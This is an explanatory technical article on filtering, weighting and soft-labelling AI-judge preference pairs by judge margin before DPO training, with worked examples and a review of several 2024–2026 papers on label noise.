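# Filtering AI-judge preference labels by margin before training stronger policies

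## Preference pairs, judge margins and the rules for filtering them

Preference alignment is the stage of training that steers a large language model towards answers people prefer. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Preference alignment uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label marking the better answer. People once supplied most of these labels, but many now come from judges, a term for any models that label preference pairs. Some judges are reward models, which give each answer a single score, and others are general-purpose language models that read both answers and pick one.

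Preference labels from both people and models contain many mistakes. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the noise rate at 20 to 40% in the data that developers use, where the noise rate is the share of pairs whose label disagrees with a trusted standard. The figures it collects range from 19 to 37% for crowd workers on one benchmark and from 21 to 37% for reward models on several. Filtering applies less trust to a judge's label when its two scores nearly tie, or when its verdict changes after the two answers swap places, by dropping such pairs before training or reducing their influence. But close comparisons may also carry finer distinctions, so a model trained without them may learn something coarser than its developers wanted.

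### How a judge's labels reach a stronger model

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from prompts with two candidate answers each. New pairs are easy to make because a language model gives different answers to the same prompt when it samples its words at random. Gao and colleagues, for instance, drew eight answers per prompt and grouped them at random into four pairs.

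The next step is to train the weak annotator, a judge smaller than the model that will learn from its labels. Afzali and colleagues take a pretrained model with 125 million or 500 million parameters and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They train it on the part of the data that has human labels, usually 30%. The annotator then scores both answers in every remaining pair. The higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen answer, y⁺, and the other becomes the rejected answer, y⁻. These pairs can be filtered or weighted before they are used to train the strong policy, the larger language model intended for users (up to 14 billion parameters in these experiments). The weak labels are used twice in this set-up, because the strong policy first goes through supervised fine-tuning on the answers that the annotator chose.

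Some pipelines put a reward model between the judge and the policy. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a language model labels the pairs, the labels are used to train a reward model, and the reward model scores the policy's new answers during reinforcement learning. The judge was mostly larger than the policy, which is common in published work. The same filtering rules apply whichever model is larger, though a small judge probably makes more mistakes to filter out.

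Researchers have two reasons to use a weaker model as the supervisor. The first is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling with a language model was over ten times cheaper than human annotation, and an annotator of 125 million parameters is cheaper to run than the large model they used. Once trained, it can also label any number of new pairs. The second is that human feedback will itself be weak supervision if models come to produce work that people cannot reliably check. Researchers can study that situation now by using a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the future system. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard experiment, which trains the small model on true labels, trains the large model on the small model's labels, and measures how much of the gap between the small model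 and a large model trained on true labels this closes. The large model often ends up better than its supervisor, presumably because pretraining has already given it much of what it needs. But when Jeon and colleagues tested on corrupted photographs unlike those the small model had trained on, the large model did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption. A strong model can therefore learn a weak supervisor's errors, and filters are meant to remove some of those errors before training.

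### From scores to probabilities

A judge that outputs scores needs some way of turning them into a preference. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Give the two answers the scores s₁ and s₂. The model states that the first answer is the better one with probability

p = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

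The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give p = 0.5, and the further s₁ rises above s₂, the closer p gets to 1. Since p depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The difference equals the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

Afzali and colleagues train their annotator with the matching loss, −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where s⁺ is the score of the answer that people preferred and s⁻ is the score of the other answer. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer is two points ahead, and 2.13 when it is two points behind. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, most strongly on pairs that the annotator ranks in the wrong order.

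A language model acting as judge has no score layer, but it can still supply a probability. Lee and colleagues give the model the prompt, both answers and some instructions, then read off how likely its next token (a word or piece of a word) is to be "1" and how likely it is to be "2". Normalising the two likelihoods to add up to one gives a probability for each answer. The first answer's probability is again a sigmoid, σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂), where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities of the two tokens, so ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ can be used in place of a difference in scores.

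### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It needs two copies of the same starting model. One stays frozen and serves as the reference, π_ref. The other, π, is the policy in training. For a prompt x and a pair of answers, compare how much more likely each answer has become under π than it was under π_ref, and subtract:

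u = β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) )

DPO loss = −log σ(u), averaged over the pairs.

The loss falls as the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's grows relative to its value in the starting model. The positive constant β sets how much the ratio must grow to reach a given u. With β = 0.5, the value that Afzali and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both use, u = 1 means that the ratio has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

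The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward difference written in terms of policy probabilities. Older methods first train a reward model, then look for the policy that maximizes reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For the optimal policy, the reward of an answer equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the difference in their β · log(π/π_ref) values can replace the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry loss.

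*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that each pair's gradient, which sets the direction and size of the training step, contains the factor σ(−u). Before the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so u is zero and the factor is ½ for every pair. The factor falls to 0.12 at u = 2 and rises to 0.88 at u = −2, where the policy has moved against the label. DPO therefore already gives more weight to pairs on which the policy disagrees with the label. When the label is right, these are the pairs the policy can learn most from, but a wrong label also gets more weight the more the policy disagrees with it.

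*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the value of u at which the pull would stop. If a label favors a given response with probability q, the loss for that pair is lowest at u = log(q / (1 − q)), which is again the log-odds. Ordinary DPO uses only one label per pair, which amounts to q = 1, so nothing in the pair's own loss stops u from growing. A soft label, a training target that gives the judge's probability instead of only the winner, restores a finite stopping point. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on soft labels, such as 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other.

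### Margin, confidence, signed gap and implicit margin

The literature uses "margin" and "confidence" for several different numbers, and most misreadings of filtering experiments come from confusing them. Four of these numbers are important to distinguish.

The judge margin, m, is the judge's score for the answer it prefers minus its score for the other. It is never negative, since the judge prefers whichever answer scored higher. An ambiguous pair is one with a small judge margin, whatever the cause. For example, the two answers may be equally good, or the judge may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

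Confidence is the margin expressed as a probability, σ(m). It is 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 as the margin grows. Margin and confidence rank pairs in the same order, so the choice between them matters only when a rule uses a specific cut-off.

The signed gap is a model's score for the answer already labeled "better" minus its score for the other answer, so it is negative when the model disagrees with the label. If the judge wrote the label itself, the signed gap equals the judge margin. The two can differ when a judge audits labels that came from people or from another model. For example, if the judge clearly prefers the answer labeled worse, the judge margin could be 3 while the signed gap is −3, and only the signed gap shows the disagreement.

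The implicit margin is the quantity u from the DPO loss, which measures the preference of the strong model being trained between the two answers. It starts at zero on every pair and changes with each training step. The judge margin comes from the annotator's scores and stays fixed after scoring.

Suppose a judge scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The judge margin is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. If a human had earlier marked B as the better answer, the judge's signed gap on the human's label would be −1. If training on the judge's label raises the policy's log-probability of A by 1.0 and of B by 0.4, the implicit margin with β = 0.5 is 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.3.

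Two published methods use an implicit margin where others use a judge margin. Tao and Li, whose earlier method Afzali and colleagues build on, train the weak annotator itself with DPO and score each answer by β · log(π/π_ref), computed on the weak model. The difference between two such scores follows the formula for an implicit margin but serves as a judge margin. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use no judge. They first train the policy with ordinary DPO, then orient its implicit margin by the reported label to get a signed gap, and lower the weight of pairs whose gap is strongly negative. The initial DPO run is necessary because every implicit margin is zero before it and carries no information about the labels.

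### The rules

The simplest hard filter, a rule that drops pairs outright, sets a threshold on confidence. Gao and colleagues keep a pair only if its confidence exceeds a chosen value t, so t = 0.5 keeps every pair and t = 1 keeps none. A threshold on confidence is also a threshold on margin, at log(t / (1 − t)). A confidence of 0.6 corresponds to a margin of about 0.41, 0.7 to 0.85, 0.8 to 1.39 and 0.9 to 2.20. The rule uses the judge's probabilities without correcting them, so it matters whether the judge is calibrated, meaning that the answers it prefers with 80% confidence are better 80% of the time. The sigmoid does not guarantee this. If a judge's margins are all twice as large as they should be, its pairs at margin 2 have the error rate that a calibrated judge's pairs have at margin 1.

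Developers can check and correct the scale of a judge's margins with a modest number of trusted labels. *TUR-DPO* (2026), an uncertainty-aware variant of DPO, collects two human labels for each of 200 examples per domain and fits a temperature to the judge. Dividing every margin by this constant brings the judge's stated probabilities closer to the observed ones.

Keeping the most confident N% of pairs avoids the problem of scale, because only the order of the pairs matters. A judge with uniformly inflated margins selects the same pairs as a calibrated one. Afzali and colleagues rank all pairs by the absolute difference between the annotator's two scores and train on the top 30, 40, 50 or 75%. However, N does not indicate the quality of the pairs kept. The top 30% from a poor judge may all have margins too small to pass a fixed threshold such as 0.8.

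Confidence weighting drops nothing. Each pair's loss is multiplied by a number that grows with the judge margin, and Afzali and colleagues use

w = 2σ(m) − 1.

The weight w = 2σ(m) − 1 is 0 for a tie and approaches 1 for a very large margin. It can be read as the chance that the label is right, σ(m), minus the chance that it is wrong, 1 − σ(m). It sometimes appears as tanh(m/2), which is equivalent by an identity that Luo and colleagues use, σ(m) = (1 + tanh(m/2)) / 2. Afzali and colleagues avoid the raw margin as a weight because it has no upper limit, and a few pairs with enormous margins could destabilise training. They also try σ(m), which never falls below 0.5 and so barely separates a tie from a clear win, and two weights that grow linearly up to a cap of 1, min(m, 1) and min(0.2m, 1). They prefer 2σ(m) − 1 after comparing the policies that each weight produced.

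At the first training step, when every implicit margin is zero, weighting and soft labels give a pair a gradient of the same size, σ(m) − 1/2. Later, the soft label stops increasing the policy's implicit margin once it reaches the judge margin, while the weighted pair keeps increasing it, at reduced strength, throughout training.

When a judge grades answers on a rating scale, the margin filter is a minimum gap in points. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight judge gpt-oss-120b grades several answers to each prompt from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-graded answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-graded the rejected one, and the pair is kept only if the top grade is above 6 and the two grades differ by at least 2. The filter also removes pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because judges and policies both tend to put too much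 weight on length. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule to prepare data for ordinary DPO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. The chosen answer must average 5 out of 5 across four criteria, and the rejected one must average at least two points less.

A gap rule can be used to simplify the training loss as well as to reduce label noise. Tsai and colleagues mainly study Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method whose theory calls for soft targets, σ of a reward difference. The practical version keeps only pairs with a large rating gap, which brings those targets close to 1, so the simpler DPO loss can approximate the exact one. This filter would be useful even if the judge never erred.

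A gap in rating points is not a judge margin in the Bradley–Terry sense, so it should be adjusted before it is passed to the sigmoid. In one variant, Lee and colleagues ask the model for a rating from 1 to 10, average the possible ratings weighted by their likelihood, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. The result is a usable reward, but two answers can differ by at most 2 points. Applying σ to that gap would therefore never give a confidence above 0.88, and a 0.9 threshold would delete the whole dataset.

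The order rule keeps a pair only if the judge picks the same answer when A is shown first and when B is shown first. Such a pair is order-consistent. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the rule to the GPT-3.5 labels they used to train a smaller judge, which left 300,000 examples. When they later ran their own judge, they counted conflicting verdicts as ties instead. The rationale for the rule is that order-consistent verdicts are right more often. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched reference labels on 60 to 69% of order-consistent pairs and 47 to 51% of the others.

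The share of pairs that the order rule discards depends heavily on the judge. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), which builds a model for ranking products in online shops, shows each pair to three judges in both orders and counts a judge as abstaining if its two verdicts conflict or if it declares a tie. On the 10,511 pairs in the released set, Gemma-4-31B picked the same product in both orders 92.7% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66.1% and Qwen3.5-122B 18.6%.

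### Which judge can support which rule

A reward model that scores answers one at a time can be used directly with the threshold, top N per cent and weighting rules. The order rule removes no pairs, even when the scores contain large errors, because the score of an answer read on its own cannot depend on which answer came first.

A language-model judge that outputs only a winner gives no margin to threshold, so the order rule may be the only one available. If the developer can read the token probabilities, as Lee and colleagues do, the margin rules are available too. Lee and colleagues run both orders, which takes two judge calls per pair, and average the results. Averaging lets a margin threshold catch much of the order problem. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. The average is 0.6, a log-odds margin of only 0.41, and a strict threshold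 removes the pair without a separate order check. The two rules can still disagree. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40 average to about 0.70, so the pair clears a margin threshold of 0.6 even though the verdict flipped. Probabilities of 0.55 in both orders pass the order rule, but the pair is nearly a tie and falls below the same threshold.

Comparative judging may also give more consistent margins than grading each answer separately. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) scored candidate answers to 300 situations both on their own and against a human-written reference, with the reference comparisons run in both orders. Different judges agreed on which of two candidates was better 74.6% of the time with separate scores and 87.7% of the time with comparisons. The paper's training pairs were built from the averaged comparisons and then filtered by margin. For overall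 quality, however, the separate scores were more reliable.

### Five pairs under each rule

If a reward-model judge is calibrated, the chance that its label is wrong on a pair with margin m is 1 − σ(m), or 1 / (1 + e^m). For margins of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, that chance is about 48%, 38%, 27%, 12% and 5%.

| Judge margin | Confidence | Chance the label is wrong | 0.8 threshold | Weight 2σ(m) − 1 |
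|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 48% | dropped | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 38% | dropped | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 27% | dropped | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 12% | kept | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5% | kept | 0.91 |

The threshold requires a margin of about 1.39, so it keeps two pairs. Keeping the top 40% would select the same two. If every margin were halved, the threshold would keep only the last pair, whose margin would be 1.5, but the top 40% would still include both.

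Filtering reduces the expected number of wrong labels from 1.29 in five pairs, a noise rate of 26%, to 0.17 in two pairs, a rate of 8%. However, the three dropped pairs contain on average 1.9 correct labels and only 1.1 wrong ones. A calibrated judge is right more often than wrong at any margin above zero, so a hard filter discards more correct labels than wrong ones on average.

Weighting gives an intermediate result. The total weight is 2.42, with 69% on the two most confident pairs and about 15% on wrong labels. In return, the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) is larger, at about 3.5 equally weighted pairs compared with 2 for the threshold.

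The error column also gives a limit on how well any rule can detect reversed labels from a single annotation. Luo and colleagues consider the case where reversed and intact labels are equally common and the true margin d is known. The lowest possible error is then 1 / (1 + e^|d|), the same expression as above. At a true margin of 1, even an ideal detector would be wrong 27% of the time.

### Quality, quantity and replacement

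Every hard filter leaves cleaner labels but fewer of them. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, each increase of 0.1 in the threshold removed almost another 20% of the data, and at 0.8 more than half the pairs were gone. At some point the loss of data must outweigh the gain in label quality, since a single flawless pair would teach a policy almost nothing. That point depends on the noise rate, the spread of the margins and the initial number of pairs, so a threshold that suits one dataset can work badly on another.

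Filtering also shortens training unless the training schedule is adjusted. With a fixed number of passes over the data, keeping 30% of the pairs cuts the number of training steps by 70%. Weighting has a milder version of this problem. In the example, the average weight of 0.48 roughly halves the loss, but the Adam family of optimisers, which Afzali and colleagues use, rescales its steps and cancels most of a uniform change.

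A developer can also replace the pairs that filtering removes. If the threshold passes 40% of pairs, the judge has to label two and a half times as many to keep the dataset the same size. Gao and colleagues deliberately did not replace the pairs they dropped, because collecting more preferences can be prohibitively expensive and because they wanted to observe the trade-off between quality and quantity. Human labels are expensive, but with a weak annotator the added expense is mostly that of generating more answers, which Afzali and colleagues describe as straightforward.

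Whether the pairs removed by filtering are replaced changes what an experiment measures. If they are not replaced, a better policy after filtering means that cleaner labels made up for the lost data, while a worse one may mean only that too little data was left. Replacing them keeps the amount of data the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of which pairs are used. A control that needs no new pairs is to train on a random subset of the original data that is the same size as the filtered set.

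Drawing more answers to the same prompt and pairing the best-graded with the worst, as the LLM-jp-4 developers do, widens the gap between grades and keeps the prompt in the dataset. However, the measured gap overstates the real one because the highest and lowest of many noisy grades are partly due to luck, and the overstatement grows with the number of answers. Replacing pairs by either method restores their number but not the original mix, because each new pair must clear the same threshold, so clear-cut comparisons replace close ones.

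## What theory predicts about small-margin pairs

Removing small-margin pairs from the training data can help or hurt a policy, depending on what the policy can learn from them. Of three papers from 2025, two argue that these pairs distort training and one argues that they are the most instructive pairs in a dataset. All three rely on assumptions that a weak annotator may not meet, and they disagree partly because they measure different margins.

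### Noise shrinks the learned margins

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) models a judge whose scores contain random errors. Let d be the true margin between two answers, positive when the first is better. The judge's margin is d + ζ, where ζ is an error unrelated to the answers, and the judge picks the first answer with probability σ(d + ζ). The error may come from human mistakes or from differences between reward models. The paper also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the answer's features, so training consists of finding the weights.

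The sigmoid flattens as its input grows, so an error that widens the margin adds less probability than an equal error in the other direction takes away. Suppose the true margin is 2, where σ(2) = 0.88, and the judge's error ζ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The judge then picks the better answer with probability 0.95 or 0.73, which averages to 0.84, and a model that fits these labels learns a margin of about 1.67. The same errors turn a margin of 4 into 3.58 and a margin of 0.5 into 0.40, so close pairs lose the largest share of their margin. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage, because the model fits the smaller margins by scaling its weights towards zero. As the errors become much larger than the true margins, the labels approach random choices and the best weights approach zero.

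Selecting wide-margin pairs has the opposite effect, which Deng and colleagues call parameter inflation. Errors seldom reverse the verdict when the margin is large, but the judge's margin includes its own error, so selecting large margins favours pairs whose error happened to be positive. In the example, a filter that requires a judge margin above 2.5 keeps only the pairs with ζ = +1, and the model learns a margin of 3, compared with 1.67 from the full data and a true margin of 2. The two effects are in opposite directions, but the argument doesn't determine which threshold would make them cancel. Deng and colleagues add that if the kept labels never conflict, larger weights always lower the loss, so they call regularisation or early stopping "indispensable".

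Their proof covers only errors that are small compared with the true margin, so it leaves out the near-ties that a filter mostly removes. The conclusion still holds for near-ties if the errors are symmetric around zero, because averaging then moves the probability towards 0.5 at any margin. It fails if the errors are biased in one direction. For example, if a judge consistently overrates long answers, the error ζ does not average out, and a wide margin may be mostly error.

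Shrinking every margin by the same factor does little lasting harm. The ranking of answers stays the same, and a developer can lower β to make a DPO policy move further from its reference. Uneven shrinkage is more harmful because it leaves the policy's preferences on fine distinctions too weak relative to its preferences on coarse ones. Dropping the close pairs cannot repair this, since those pairs contain the fine distinctions.

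### The gap between the right loss and the actual loss

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same filter from the labels. If people prefer the first answer with probability p, the ideal training loss counts the pair in both directions, with weight p for the first answer winning and 1 − p for the second. Most datasets record one verdict per pair, and training gives it a weight of 1. Estimating p by collecting repeated verdicts would be very expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that, for p between 0.3 and 0.7, getting within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 annotations per pair, depending on the confidence level. They therefore look for the pairs on which the single-verdict loss differs least from the ideal one.

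For a pair on which the model's scores differ by s, the two losses differ by (1 − p) · s. The mean squared error over the dataset is therefore the average of (1 − p)² s². Lin and colleagues write this as a product:

[ Var(p) + (1 − E(p))² ] · E(s²)

The first factor is small when p is high on average and varies little, hence the "high and consistent" in the title. A developer can estimate p from a first reward model trained on all the data, then keep the pairs with the largest gaps.

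Splitting the average into a product is only valid if p and s are unrelated, but the paper defines p as σ(s). Substituting σ(s) for p gives an error of s / (1 + e^s) on a single pair. This error rises from 0 for a tie to 0.05 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.27 at 1, peaks near 1.28, then falls to 0.24 at 2 and 0.14 at 3. Taken literally, the formula implies that developers should remove pairs with middling margins first and keep the near-ties, because when a model scores two answers equally, the loss is the same whichever one is labeled the winner.

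The argument works better if s is the gap of a model partway through training on hard labels, since that gap can grow well beyond what p justifies. At s = 3, the error is 1.2 on a pair with p = 0.6 and 0.15 on a pair with p = 0.95. The damage comes from pushing the model as far on close pairs as on clear ones. Filtering prevents this by removing the close pairs, and soft labels prevent it by training the model toward p.

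How the labels arise also matters. If people provide the labels and p reflects how often they disagree, then among ten similar pairs with p = 0.6, about six labels point one way and four the other, so the combined loss is close to the ideal one without any filter. An AI judge that always prefers its higher-scoring answer would label all ten the same way. The argument therefore fits judge-labelled data better than the human-labelled dialogues on which Lin and colleagues tested it.

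Neither paper's theory accounts for any harm from training only on wide margins, though there are reasons to expect some. Policy quality fell when Lin and colleagues kept less than roughly 60% of the data, and they believe the remaining pairs were so uniform that the reward model learned a simplified preference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) similarly suggests that pairs with large preference differences may contain simple patterns that teach a model features that do not generalize. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) identifies another problem, that preference models become sensitive when probabilities approach 0 or 1. Under Bradley–Terry, raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the margin by 0.04, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the margin by 0.70. A small error in a judge's stated confidence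 therefore changes the margin far more on a wide-margin pair.

### Small gaps and large gradients

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite selection. The size of the DPO gradient on a pair is the product of β, σ(−u), and a term that measures how strongly the implicit margin responds to changes in the policy's parameters. Because σ(−u) shrinks as the policy comes to agree with the label, they conclude that the pairs with the smallest gaps produce the largest training steps. They also regard these pairs as the richest in information, because the entropy of a preference, which measures its uncertainty, is highest at 50:50.

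The gap in this argument is a policy's, not a judge's. Qi and colleagues compute it from a Llama 3 model before and after preference training. A judge can have a large margin on a pair that a policy has not yet learned, and that is a good pair to train on. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 rated, Deng and colleagues found that an external reward model's margins were only weakly correlated with the implicit margins of a small DPO-trained model. Filters on these two margins would therefore keep quite different pairs.

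A pair is more useful for training when the policy is uncertain about it, because the policy still has something to learn, but less useful when the judge is uncertain, because the label is less reliable. A label that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits of information about which of two answers is better, against 0.47 bits for a label that is right 88% of the time. The same conclusion follows from the gradient. When the policy's implicit margin u is 0, every pair produces a step of the same size, but steps from wrong labels cancel some of the steps from right ones. The average fraction left is 2σ(m) − 1, where m is the judge's margin, and Afzali and colleagues use this fraction as their weight. The most useful pairs combine a wide judge margin with a small implicit margin.

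Another problem with the argument is that σ(−u) is largest where the policy disagrees with the label, not at u = 0. Qi and colleagues set this case aside, arguing that well-aligned data should not contain it. But they rank pairs by signed gap, lowest first, so any such pairs are selected before the close ones. Such disagreement may be common. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five public DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model agreed with the recorded winner on only 70 to 80% of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, but some of the labels it disagreed with are probably wrong.

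Qi and colleagues do not analyse the last term in the gradient. The implicit margin depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the difference between the gradients of those log-probabilities. If the answers share most of their wording, the two gradients largely cancel. A pair whose gap is small because its answers are nearly identical may therefore produce a very small step.

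Finally, the gap comes from a different model than the one being trained. Qi and colleagues train other models on the selected pairs, and these all start with the same factor, ½, on every pair. The argument works only if pairs that are hard for one policy are also hard for another. Deng and colleagues partly support this with their finding that the implicit margins of Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated, but the two models belong to the same family.

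The same paper shows that a large step need not mean useful learning. Deng and colleagues trained models on pairs with the widest positive gaps, on pairs with gaps near zero, and on pairs with the most negative gaps. The training loss fell quickly on the widest and the most negative pairs but settled at a consistently higher level on the near-zero pairs, as it would if the steps kept cancelling each other. The most negative pairs gave much worse policies despite the quick fall in loss, which suggests that a model can learn bad labels as easily as good ones.

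### What weighting and dropping throw away

Everything so far concerns which answer is better, but a judge's margin also contains information about how much better it is. Write p for the judge's confidence, σ(m), and let u be positive when the policy agrees with the judge. The soft-label loss is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u).

Since p = (2p − 1) + (1 − p), this is equal to

−(2p − 1) log σ(u) + (1 − p) · [ −log σ(u) − log σ(−u) ].

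The first part is the confidence-weighted loss, because 2p − 1 is the weight 2σ(m) − 1. The bracket in the second part is the loss on a pair that appears twice, once with each answer as the winner. It is lowest at u = 0 and rises on both sides, so it pulls the implicit margin back towards zero. A soft label of 0.6 is therefore equivalent to a definite label with weight 0.2 plus a 50/50 label with weight 0.8, and confidence weighting drops the 50/50 part.

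For a pair with p = 0.6, the soft-label loss is lowest when u equals the judge margin, about 0.41. At that point the weighted part pushes u up with a strength of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the second part pushes it down with a strength of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. At u = 2, the upward push is only 0.02 and the downward push is 0.30, so training on the soft label brings u back down. The confidence-weighted loss has only the upward push, with a weight of 0.2, so u keeps growing.

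On an exact tie, the weight is zero, while a soft label only pulls the implicit margin towards zero. Weighting therefore removes the tie from training, as a hard filter does, and loses the judge's finding that the two answers are equally good. A hard filter also affects the pairs it keeps. With a threshold of 0.8, a pair with a margin of 2 passes and trains at full strength on a hard label, so its implicit margin can grow beyond 2.

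### When the discarded part is worth having

The pull towards zero helps only if the judge's near-tie reflects answers of similar quality. If the judge failed to tell a good answer from a bad one, a soft label near 0.5 would teach the policy to treat unequal answers as equal, and could override a correct preference it learned in pretraining. Dropping the pair is safer in this case. The risk is considerable with a weak annotator, because weak supervision is useful only if the strong policy has already learned things that the annotator has not. *PLC-DPO* (2026) separates preference-uninformative pairs from correctly labelled pairs and reversed ones.

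Soft labels also depend on calibration more than filters do, because they use the size of the margin and not just its rank. If a judge's margins are all twice as large as they should be, a pair that should get p = 0.6 gets p = 0.69, and its implicit margin converges to 0.81 instead of 0.41. The confidence weight on the same pair nearly doubles, from 0.2 to 0.38.

Some errors have nothing to do with the margin. An annotator clicks the wrong button, or a script swaps two columns, and wide-margin pairs suffer as often as close ones. When the labels come from such a source, keeping the wide-margin pairs does not lower the noise rate, although a strongly negative signed gap may still reveal an individual mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a correction for this case known as robust DPO. If the probability of a random flip is ε, the corrected loss is

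[ (1 − ε) · L − ε · L_flipped ] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the DPO loss on the label as given and L_flipped is the loss with the two answers swapped. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. At ε = 0.2 it comes to 1.33 L − 0.33 L_flipped. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20%, which is lower than the 20 to 40% that Gao and colleagues give.

A developer who knows the noise rate could use it in either of two opposite ways, both listed in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. Conservative DPO softens every label by the same amount, which limits how far the policy can follow a label that might be wrong. Robust DPO tries to recover the result of training on clean labels. At a noise rate of 0.2, conservative DPO adds a fifth of the flipped loss and stops pushing u up at 1.39. Robust DPO subtracts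 a third of the flipped loss, and its upward push on u never falls below a third of the maximum in ordinary DPO. Without early stopping or a limit on the loss, robust DPO can therefore push u up indefinitely.

The decomposition treats the implicit margin u of each pair as if training could set it independently, but all the margins depend on the same parameters. Conflicting pairs elsewhere in the data can therefore keep u small even without soft labels. Removing the pull does the most harm when the kept labels all agree with each other, the case in which Deng and colleagues warn that the weights can grow without limit. Because the parameters are shared, training on wide-margin pairs also changes the policy's preferences on the dropped pairs, in whatever direction the features of the wide-margin pairs imply.

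Early stopping weakens the case for soft labels. No training run lasts long enough for u to become infinite. Weighted and softly labelled pairs start with equal gradients, so a short run at a low learning rate may end before the difference between them matters.

### Objectives that keep the close pairs

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that keeps every pair and trains on soft labels. The target probability is σ(γm), where m is the difference between two quality ratings. The ratings came from GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 10 in one dataset and from Reddit votes in another. Neither is a log-odds scale, so the constant γ converts the difference to log-odds. Kim and colleagues tune γ on validation accuracy. In their illustration, a poem rated 10 gets a target of 0.95 against one rated 1 and 0.7 against one rated 7. If γ is zero, every target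 is 0.5, and as γ grows, the targets approach hard labels.

The training curves match the prediction about runaway margins. Kim and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters on the GPT-4 ratings and tracked its implicit margins on held-out pairs. Ordinary DPO and margin matching gave similar margins for two passes over the data. In the third pass, the DPO margin rose sharply while the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 160 test conversations, fell, though this does not prove that one change caused the other. With margin matching, the margins stayed moderate and the score kept improving. Margin matching also improved calibration. On pairs drawn from earlier preference datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.20 for the DPO model and 0.10 for the margin-matched one. Both sources of ratings were informative, so the experiment does not show what happens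 with a judge whose small margins reflect ignorance.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, changes the margins deliberately. His starting point is earlier work which found that clear pairs train best with a high β and close pairs with a low one. Margin-Adaptive DPO first trains a reward model on the preference data, then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight

w = σ(c · m) / σ(m).

The coefficient c is above 1 for margins below a threshold τ and below 1 for margins above it, changing smoothly between them. The method therefore strengthens the preference on close pairs and weakens it on clear ones, the reverse of confidence weighting. Rho proves that the best implicit margin for a close pair is c · m instead of m. With c = 4, the maximum in one of his experiments, a pair with a judge margin of 0.41 gets a target of 1.62, which raises the confidence from the judge's 0.6 to 0.83. Close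 pairs stay in training, but the policy learns a stronger preference on them than the judge had.

The finite target depends on labels that go both ways. If the 0.41 pair appears many times with labels drawn at the judge's probabilities, labels for the preferred answer have a weight of 1.39, labels for the other answer have a weight of 0.41, and the combined loss is lowest at 1.62. Drawing labels this way is a reasonable model of the human preferences in Rho's experiments. If an AI judge labels the pair once, only the weight of 1.39 remains, and a hard-label loss multiplied by a constant still has no minimum. On judge-written labels, Margin-Adaptive DPO is therefore only a weighting scheme, with weights between 0.5 and 2.

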